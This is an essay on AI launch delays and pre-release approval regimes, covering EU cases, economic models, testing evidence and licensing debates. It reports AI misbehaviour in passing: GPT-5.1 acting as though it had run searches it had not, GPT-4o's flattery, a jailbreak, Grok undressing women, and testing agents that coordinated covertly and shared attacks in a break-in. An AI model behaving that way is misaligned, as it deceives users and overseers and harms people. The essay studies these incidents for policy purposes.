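The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all three launches, so these delays aren't evidence of what those duties do. None of the three products needed a licence. A law can still delay a launch when no licence is needed, either because a company has not yet done something the law requires or because it can't tell what the law requires. A company may also hold a product back to put pressure on regulators. The first kind of delay should end when the company does what was missing, the second when somebody clarifies the rules, and the third when one side gives in.

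Bard's delay was the one most closely tied to a legal duty. The GDPR requires companies to assess privacy risks before processing personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. In June 2023, Ireland's data protection authority said Google had announced a launch for that week without showing it such an assessment. Google postponed the launch, answered the regulator's questions, added privacy notices and controls, and released Bard a month later.

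That accounts for one month of the almost four-month delay in the EU. Britain had kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving the EU, yet Google opened Bard there on the same day as in the United States. Italy's order against ChatGPT, issued nine days after Bard's first launch, may have made Google more careful about the rest of Europe.

Meta's delay seems to have come more from uncertainty, and partly from bargaining. In June 2024 the Irish authority asked Meta not to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta said that without such data it could offer only a "second-rate experience", and that it couldn't launch Meta AI in Europe for the moment. The regulator had not banned the assistant itself. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities published general guidance on AI models, which may have reassured the company. Three months later Meta launched a text-only version that it said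 it had not trained on EU users' data. If it could launch without the data then, it could probably have done so earlier, which suggests that its warning was partly meant to persuade the regulator to allow the training.

Apple gave the Digital Markets Act as its reason for delaying Apple Intelligence in the EU. The law requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own, and Apple said in June 2024 that complying could compromise users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the new features would hold back competitors. Apple offered Apple Intelligence in the EU from the start on Mac computers, whose operating system the law did not cover, which supports its claim that the law was the obstacle. Bargaining is a weaker explanation for the end of the delay, because Apple announced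 the April 2025 release date in October 2024 without having won any visible concession. Part of the wait was also ordinary work, since the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions came out in the same update.

These three products are well known because they were late, so they are weak evidence of how often European launches are delayed. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count that includes on-time launches. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5 on time in the EU, on the same day as in the United States, 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for new general-purpose models took effect. SB 53 has had no visible effect on release dates. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart while the law was in force, and the delays to both models had other causes.

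## When delaying a launch is worth its cost

When a developer delays a launch, the public goes without the product's benefits in the meantime. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how people discover the product's harms. If testers can find them in a laboratory, a delay gives them time to do so before anyone is hurt. If the harms appear only when millions of people use the product, a delay postpones their discovery.

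Economists have modelled both situations, as well as one in which companies already know about the harms but have reasons not to tell officials.

### Waiting until the risk is clearer

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

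In this model society learns simply by waiting. Let *m* be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let *k* be the yearly rate at which it would strike. While nothing goes wrong, *m* falls each year by about

*k* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. If 20 years pass without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8 per cent.

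A sector should switch once

extra output this year > *m* × *k* × *s* × *L*,

where *s* is the chance that it couldn't switch back and *L* is the total future loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors with the least to lose switch earliest. In the example, every sector has switched after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, the switch takes almost 60 years.

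A better technology should spread more slowly because its misuse does more damage, and *L* therefore rises with its abilities. It should spread faster when the possible damage is smaller than the value of what the technology produces.

The long waits also depend on how much weight the model gives the distant future. It discounts future losses by 4 per cent a year, but the damage grows by up to 3.8 per cent a year and never ends for a sector that is stuck, so damage a century away can count almost as much as damage next year. If people could eventually repair the harm, *L* would be much smaller and the right delay much shorter.

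Acemoglu and Lensman also show that companies switch to a new technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing the use of the technology, or temporarily barring it from the sectors where it could do the most harm. Their model is about how widely an economy uses a technology, so it supports temporary limits on dangerous uses more directly than it supports holding back a whole product.

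Their key assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that early use might speed up learning.

### Launching in order to learn

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that AI's harms are learned about through real use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

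His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *B* in each period, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage *D*, which is larger than *B*. The technology is harmful with probability *m*, and a planner gives the second period weight *w*. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of the economy using it. The planner therefore learns for certain whether it is harmful if everyone adopts it in the first period, and learns nothing if no one does.

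A planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if *B* were greater than *mD*. If adoption is reversible, though, the planner can adopt fully and withdraw the technology if harm appears. That plan is worth

*B* − *mD* + *w*(1 − *m*)*B*,

which is positive whenever *m* is below (1 + *w*)*B* / (*D* + *wB*). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.)

Suppose that *B* is 1, *D* is 4 and *w* is 0.9. Without learning, the planner should refuse any technology with more than a 25 per cent chance of being harmful. With learning, the limit rises to about 39 per cent, because the chance of a good second period justifies risking a bad first one.

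The table shows how much of the economy should adopt in the first period under Gans's model, given these invented numbers. The laboratory tests in the last two columns would identify half of all harmful technologies without anyone adopting them.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory tests, reversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
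|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Faster adoption is clearly better only when harms become apparent through use and people can reverse the adoption. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold some of it back, while a mildly pessimistic one should allow some as an experiment. Both policies resemble a limited preview or a staged release. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development.

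Gans's case for speed also assumes that harm becomes visible within one period and that withdrawal is free, but neither is guaranteed. If a harm takes ten years to appear, a quick launch increases the number of people affected before anyone can detect it.

He accepts that laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond.

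### Asking companies that know more than the regulator

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) examines why officials often can't avoid this problem by asking the developers. In its model, a regulator must approve or ban an innovation without knowing how good it is. The companies know, and the one with the best product will take the whole market. The regulator's payoff is the quality of the winning product, minus a penalty if that quality falls below a threshold for harm.

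A newcomer earns nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so it recommends approval even if its product is harmful, and the regulator learns little from its advice. The incumbent is more credible because it already makes money under the existing rules. It recommends approval only if its new product is better than its existing one and would also beat every competitor's. The regulator can trust that recommendation but will hear it less often as the number of competitors grows.

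Let *F* be the chance that any one new product is worse than the existing one, and let *n* be the number of companies. If the regulator bans the innovation unless persuaded otherwise, Callander and Li's assumptions imply that the probability of approval is

(1 − *F*ⁿ) / *n*.

If *F* is one half, that probability is 50 per cent with one company and about 19 per cent with five. Yet with five companies there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one new product beats the existing one. Competition therefore makes approval less likely even though it makes a good product more likely. If the regulator approves by default, the mistake is instead to approve a harmful innovation, and more competition makes the harm harder to discover.

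Callander and Li use FM radio as their historical example. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant company in AM broadcasting, told the US communications regulator that FM signals would interfere with AM stations and with television. The regulator restricted FM, and the public waited well over a decade for a better technology.

Callander and Li's model excludes cases where a company can give the regulator hard evidence for its claims. Testing before release provides that evidence for some risks, such as hacking, but not for a chatbot's effect on schools. Most frontier developers also fall between newcomer and incumbent, since they want to launch their next AI model but could lose sales of the current one in a scandal.

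Companies' public disclosures leave out much of what later goes wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risk statements that companies must file for investors in the United States. Of 1,901 incidents with filings before and after them, half were of a type the company had never disclosed. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. This doesn't prove that companies knew about those harms and hid them, because the law requires them to disclose only risks that matter to investors. But a regulator who relies on companies to volunteer information will probably hear least about harms to society, which are also the hardest to test for.

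### A break-even calculation for a single launch

A simpler calculation is more useful for deciding whether to hold back one model. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the model has a serious flaw;
- *q*, the chance that a review finds and fixes the flaw;
- *H*, the harm the flaw would do if nobody corrected it;
- *r*, the share of that harm that a correction after launch would avoid;
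- *b*, the benefit the public gets from the model each month;
- *T*, the length of the delay in months.

The review pays for itself if

*pq*(1 − *r*)*H* > *bT*.

Delaying a launch is worthwhile when the harm that the review can be expected to prevent, and that a later correction would not, is greater than the benefit lost by waiting.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.5, *H* is 1,000, *b* is 20 and *T* is 1. If a later correction would avoid 80 per cent of the harm (*r* = 0.8), the review prevents a loss of 10 but causes a loss of 20, so the developer should launch. If no correction is possible (*r* = 0), the review prevents a loss of 50 and still causes a loss of 20, so the developer should wait. The two losses are equal when *r* is 0.6.

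A shorter review can be worth its cost even when a longer one is not, because testers often find the easiest flaws early. If a one-week review found 30 per cent of serious flaws, it would prevent harm worth 6 and cost about 5, even with *r* at 0.8.

The value of *r* depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. It can be high for a hosted model but is close to zero for misuse of open weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The same flaw can therefore justify a month's review before a developer publishes weights but not before it launches a hosted service.

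Hosting doesn't guarantee a high *r*, though, as the saved pictures from Grok's image editor showed. The value also falls over time if, as Callander argues, policymakers become less able to reverse AI adoption while the industry gains political power.

A developer making this calculation for itself will tend to launch too soon because, as Acemoglu and Lensman argue, it may bear only part of *H*.

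### What the formula leaves out

If a competitor is about to release an equivalent model and 60 per cent of the harm would happen anyway, *H* falls to 400, and the review in the example breaks even only when *r* is zero. But the public also loses less from the delay, because customers can use the competitor's product in the meantime. Competition weakens the case for waiting most when the rival model is just as dangerous but much less useful. The developer itself may still lose a lot from waiting. This helps explain why companies and governments disagree about delays that do the public little harm.

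A delay can also help people outside the company prepare, even if reviewers find nothing. Suppose a month's warning lets software makers fix enough weaknesses to avoid harm worth 12. Adding that to the left side of the formula raises the total from 10 to 22 when *r* is 0.8, so waiting becomes worthwhile. Project Glasswing was an attempt to gain this kind of time. A limited preview also reduces the cost of the delay, because the chosen customers already benefit from the model.

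The formula includes only harm that starts with the launch, but delaying a launch doesn't limit a model's use inside the company and may prolong it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists 22 documented incidents, only one of which happened in deployment. A review meant to prevent harm from internal use has to come before employees start using the model.

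### Which harms testing finds

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of *q* for different harms. Some of the best comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to simulate a launch. They took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. Automated graders then checked the new replies for misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026.

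The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour that had reached ChatGPT users in that period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI didn't catch this before launch, but the rehearsal would have. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, the fault was fairly common and not very harmful, and the method found it in hindsight.

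The method was less reliable at predicting how often a fault would occur. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that the calculator trick would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better where the rates changed substantially. The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

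Like other short tests, the rehearsal can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

This kind of test falls between the two models of learning. It takes place before launch, as Acemoglu and Lensman would want, but it needs records of how people used the last model, which exist only because the company launched it. It therefore supports learning from use and gives developers a reason to pause before the next release. It would help least with a new kind of product, which has no earlier conversations to draw on. Outside testers usually lack these records too. When the team used a public collection of older chats instead, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for guessing.

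A 2025 ChatGPT update shows that more testing time isn't always enough to catch a problem. The update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same results. The user trial was a small attempt to learn from real use, but its results were misleading because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief mistake could affect many of them.

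| Problem | When people found it | Would a longer review have helped? | What a later correction could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software | Before any public launch | Anthropic's ordinary tests were enough | Little, once attackers had found flaws with it |
| GPT-5.1's calculator trick | After launch | Yes, if it had included a rehearsal | Nearly everything |
| GPT-4o's flattery | After launch | Only with a test designed for flattery | Future replies, but not advice people had already followed |
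| Fable 5's jailbreak | Within two days of launch | Perhaps, though thousands of hours of testing had missed it | Most of the risk |
| Grok's undressing of women | After launch | Yes, and an afternoon would have been enough | Very little |

Of these cases, the argument for a delay was strongest for Grok, where *q* was high and *r* was low. It was weakest for GPT-4o, because the existing tests gave misleading results and OpenAI could restore the old version. Mythos Preview fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption best, since Anthropic learned about the danger without selling the model to the public.

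These are only the cases that people noticed and reported, so they are weak evidence of how common each type of harm is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general gap between how models perform in tests and in real use. It cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms surface only after release.

Testers can also miss a harm because they examine one answer at a time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. In one case, the fault was in how the product was designed to interact with a child, so checking individual replies would have missed it. In another, the institution using the system was best placed to prevent the harm, and no test of the model could have shown whether the institution would do so.

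The same study warns that public reports favour sudden, newsworthy harms over slow or private ones. This is also a problem for Gans's argument, because society learns about a harm from a launch only if someone notices it. If a chatbot gradually weakened children's ability to write, a month of testing would probably not reveal it, and neither would the first month after launch. Researchers would have to follow pupils who did and did not use the chatbot, perhaps for years.

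## Who should be able to stop a launch

In the United States and Britain, the developer normally decides whether delaying a launch is worthwhile, and it has an incentive to launch too soon. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) calls this a market failure that direct government regulation seems best placed to correct.

The government also has the most leverage before anyone depends on the product. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) adds three technical reasons for acting that early. Dangerous abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and testers may miss them. Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Models can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

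### How approval would work

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for models that could cause large-scale harm, and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once the developer had shown compliance with safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require a company to protect its model weights from theft and assess the risks before it started training.

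Salvador works this out as a procedure, based mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use, and the agency decides whether the model is covered.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts what it will be able to do at several points along the way, and shows that its data centres are secure.
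3. During training, the developer tests unfinished versions. If their abilities run far ahead of the predictions, the agency can demand more security or order a pause. Meanwhile the two sides agree on a list of requirements for launch and an experiment to check each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency verifies them. The model can launch only if it meets every requirement.
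5. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring the model and can order a recall.

Salvador points out that a regulator with the power to recall a product effectively controls launches too, since no company wants to release something it will have to withdraw. By that reasoning, the Commerce Department became an approval regulator of sorts when it forced Fable 5 offline.

### The comparison with medicines

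Supporters of approval often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gained the power to keep new drugs off the market because of a disaster. In 1937 an American company tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and shipped it nationwide. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse an application. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, later rejected an application to sell thalidomide, and most of the birth defects the drug caused were in other countries. In 1962 Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required companies to show in trials that their drugs worked.

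The thalidomide case is good evidence that the power to refuse approval can prevent harm that recalls and lawsuits would only have addressed later. Like AI developers, drug companies know much more about their products than the public does. But the comparison is flawed in several ways.

Regulators can say fairly precisely what a safe drug or aircraft has to do. One FAA rule, for example, requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a general-purpose model, and Salvador considers the difficulty of demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling problem for the scheme. Unlike a pill, a model can also change after approval, gaining abilities when users give it new tools, train it further or find better ways to prompt it. It can also do damage before anyone sells it, whereas a drug locked in a laboratory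 is harmless.

The FDA's drug reviews are also slow relative to AI development. The median review of a new drug took 11 months in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980. At its 2026 pace of eight weeks between major models, OpenAI could finish about six during one 11-month review. AI reviews should be much quicker, since testers can run most experiments on a model faster than a clinical trial. The 60-day review period in the 1938 law is probably a better guide to how long AI reviews could take.

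The case for requiring approval is in one respect stronger for AI models than for drugs. Patients bear most of the risk of a new drug and can refuse it, but people whose hospital is attacked with a model's help never chose to use the model.

### Whether officials know enough

How well a power to block launches works depends on the staff who use it. CISA is one of the agencies responsible for testing under the June order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. The Treasury, which took on a leading role, has expertise in threats to banks but not in AI more widely. For comparison, the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 people. According to figures Salvador cites, about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates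 work in government, compared with about 9 per cent of all doctorate holders.

Supporters reply that an AI agency could be much smaller because it would examine only a few models a year. It could charge developers fees, as the FDA does, and hire academics for particular reviews. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also argues that regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles, supervising companies closely, and writing more specific rules as officials learn.

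This answer is reasonable only if the government is hiring experts rather than dismissing them. The workload may not stay small either. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at the 10²⁶ threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The agency would then need a higher threshold to keep its workload manageable, but a lower one to keep catching models with the same abilities.

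### Established companies and capture

AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models, so thousands of applications would share the same security flaws. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. AI companies' involvement in the idea adds to suspicion of it. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

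Approval can favour established companies even if officials are honest. Salvador accepts that companies with many past applications are likely to get faster decisions and face a smaller burden of proof. They can also keep selling their previous model during a review, while a newcomer with one product earns nothing.

The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small companies, and that governments could subsidise the few newcomers above it. As with safety reporting, the price of computing power is a bigger barrier, since the largest training run was on course to cost $1 billion by 2027. To keep the regulator independent, Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, rotating their roles, and consulting a wide range of groups. These measures would make corruption and excessive friendliness with companies less likely. They would do little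 about the advantage companies have if they have applied before, which a subsidy can only partly offset.

### Favouritism

An administration could also use power over launches to reward friends and punish critics. The James Madison Institute warns that when a developer needs only approval to start earning revenue, the White House can extract concessions, including limits on what a model says. The Brennan Center adds that some developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. It also cites media reports that David Sacks, after leaving the White House, persuaded Trump to postpone the June order and dropped his opposition once the review window had shrunk to 30 days.

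The unpublished US framework makes such influence hard to detect. A source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that determine which models the framework covers.

Supporters of a formal power can answer that these are arguments for a statute. The lack of a licensing law did not protect Anthropic in June, and Congress could publish the criteria, require written reasons and put a civilian agency in charge, as Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants.

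Publishing the standard addresses the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about power, because officials can still apply a standard such as "unacceptable risk" more gently to their friends. Courts offer some protection. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon had abused its power unconstitutionally when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But a developer that will need approval again in two months may hesitate to sue the agency that grants it.

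### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to require permission before publication, a requirement lawyers call a prior restraint. In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court. If models or their outputs count as speech, a law that requires approval before launch may raise the same problem.

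Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a carefully written approval law would probably survive. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which only a machine can read. Text that a person produces with a model would probably also count as that person's speech. Even then, a licensing scheme can be lawful if it has four safeguards:

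- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The legal standard can also depend on what officials test. If they check whether a model can break into a network, a court may decide that they are regulating conduct and ask only whether the rule serves an important public interest. If they refuse approval because of what the model writes, such as instructions for a biological weapon, they may have to meet a much stricter standard by showing that the interest is compelling and the rule is narrow. Mark and Scher think a rule against weapons instructions could meet that standard. A test like China's, which scores answers on political subjects, would almost certainly not meet it.

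The principle-based approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend fits poorly with this case law. Broad principles help an inexperienced regulator, but they make it harder to show that the standards are clear. That would be even harder under the American practice of 2026, which uses a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework. However, a developer that agrees to wait may find it hard to show a court that anyone restrained it.

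These predictions are uncertain because the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that even lighter rules, such as laws requiring companies to disclose information, may violate the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test case.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

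The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that a sweeping approval regime would weaken American leadership in AI. Licensing also can't stop people who ignore it. AI as Normal Technology predicted in 2023 that licensing would bring a few years' delay at most, because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition system to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

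Delaying a launch by even a few months can help defenders, as in Project Glasswing, and may lose the developer little ground. If Mythos Preview's lead was 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic estimated, a 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it. That loss would be only in sales, because the developer could keep working on its next model during the review.

The review would be a bigger burden on the company if its own staff couldn't use the model until it ended. Nolan cites an Axios report that the White House framework limits employees' access while the government evaluates a model. Limiting access would reduce the risk from internal use, but it could also slow work on the next model, because developers increasingly rely on their newest models for research.

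The objection still holds for a foreign company that publishes its weights, because people elsewhere could download the model and use it to attack the country that had refused it.

### What a passed test would mean

Official approval could also make people careless. Salvador warns that a list of very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety if it leaves out something important. Users often find problems that testers missed. One user discovered that the word "solidgoldmagikarp" made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction, years after the company released the model.

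Defenders of approval reply that it can be provisional. In 2024 the FAA grounded all Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft, a type it had already certified, until inspectors had checked them. An AI agency could likewise suspend a hosted model until it had been checked, though not a model whose weights were already public. It could also certify only that a model had passed particular tests. UK AISI in effect does this, since it refuses to call any system safe.

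### Whether launch is the right checkpoint

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who now heads CSET, objects to requiring tests or approvals just before launch. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so these checks "could easily turn out to be rushed", she wrote in an email quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Unreleased models can also leak, or staff can misuse them. She told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from internal use. Extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would lengthen the time companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine.

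OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in supports her. At a security conference in August 2026, the company's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents being used to test an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. According to Nolan, the agents later shared partial attacks and divided the work. A review just before launch would probably have come too late to prevent this.

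Toner suggests regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. She would combine this with outside audits, legal liability, and a government agency that understands the technology well enough to question companies about their testing. Companies would have less reason to rush an assessment because no launch would depend directly on its date. Assessors would also see models that companies might never release to the public.

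But they could miss a model that moved quickly from training to launch. Suppose assessments happen every 13 weeks, on a schedule unrelated to releases. If a model is ready for testing *t* weeks before its launch, the chance that an assessment falls in that period is

*t* / 13, for *t* up to 13.

The chance is about 31 per cent with four weeks and about 77 per cent with ten weeks of internal use. An assessment could also come before the developer had finished the public version's safeguards, which Anthropic and the government argued about in the case of Fable 5. Assessors who found a serious danger would still need someone with the authority to act on it.

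These gaps are a reason to add a short check of the safeguards at launch, when assessors would already know the model's main abilities. Salvador's procedure also reaches models early, but it gives the government much more control because it requires approval before training as well as before launch.

### Other ways to stop a launch

Several designs would give the government less power than full approval. Each deals with some of the objections and leaves others.

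| Design | What can stop a launch | Objection it answers best | Objection it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with a deadline | A refusal within a fixed period; otherwise the launch goes ahead | Long delays that cost developers their lead | Lack of expertise, because an overworked agency lets models through |
| Outside audits | Nothing, unless the law gives a bad audit some force | Lack of expertise in government | Capture, if developers choose and pay the auditors; false assurance |
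| Liability after harm | Only the developer's fear of being sued | Favouritism and prior restraint | Foreign developers beyond the courts' reach |
| Temporary block reviewed by a court | An official's order, which expires unless a judge upholds it | Favouritism and much of the free-speech problem | Lack of expertise; open weights already published |
| Regular assessments | Nothing, without a separate power to block | Rushed reviews and risks from internal use | Models launched between assessments |

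Notice with a deadline resembles the drug law of 1938. Unlike full approval, it lets a developer launch once the deadline passes, even if the agency hasn't finished its review. Suppose an agency needs 20 days to review each model and three developers submit models on the same day. If it reviews them one at a time, it finishes on days 20, 40 and 60. With a 30-day deadline, the second model launches half-reviewed and the third launches unreviewed. Under full approval, both would wait. The Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what would happen under the June order if officials hadn't finished after 30 days.

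Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favours reports of harmful incidents and outside audits overseen by government. Officials could then learn about risks and check companies' claims without hiring many more people. Someone would still have to define terms such as "dangerous capabilities", which the brief says are neither self-evident nor neutral. Salvador doubts that private regulators could take over the job entirely, because a few developers launching a few models a year would hardly support a competitive market for private regulation.

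Liability involves officials least, so it leaves them the fewest opportunities for favouritism. But Salvador argues that it gives companies little reason to invent better safeguards, since a court is unlikely to find a company negligent for doing what the rest of the industry does. Negligence would also be hard to prove when nobody fully understands how a model works.

A temporary block can satisfy most of Mark and Scher's safeguards, because it has a time limit, a judge reviews it, and the government must prove its case. It also does not affect most launches. But officials have to notice the danger in time, which they can hardly do without testing or audits. The judge may know even less about AI than the agency, and a vague standard such as "imminent catastrophic risk" would give both a lot of discretion. A temporary block therefore works best alongside regular assessments or audits, which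 supply the evidence but cannot stop a launch.

### Public opinion

The public seems to support advance approval, though the evidence is old. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls. In January 2022, 52 per cent of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA does with drugs. In a later survey, conducted in April, support was 70 per cent. The paper doesn't give the exact questions or the sample sizes, so the difference may reflect the wording as much as a change in opinion.

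Both polls also predate the government's intervention against Fable 5, so respondents could support an AI version of the FDA without having seen officials take away a product they used. A general question about approval also doesn't show whether people would accept a month's wait or whom they would trust to decide. Pollsters would learn more by asking about a particular design and stating its drawbacks, for example whether officials should be able to delay a model for 30 days if a court could overrule them.
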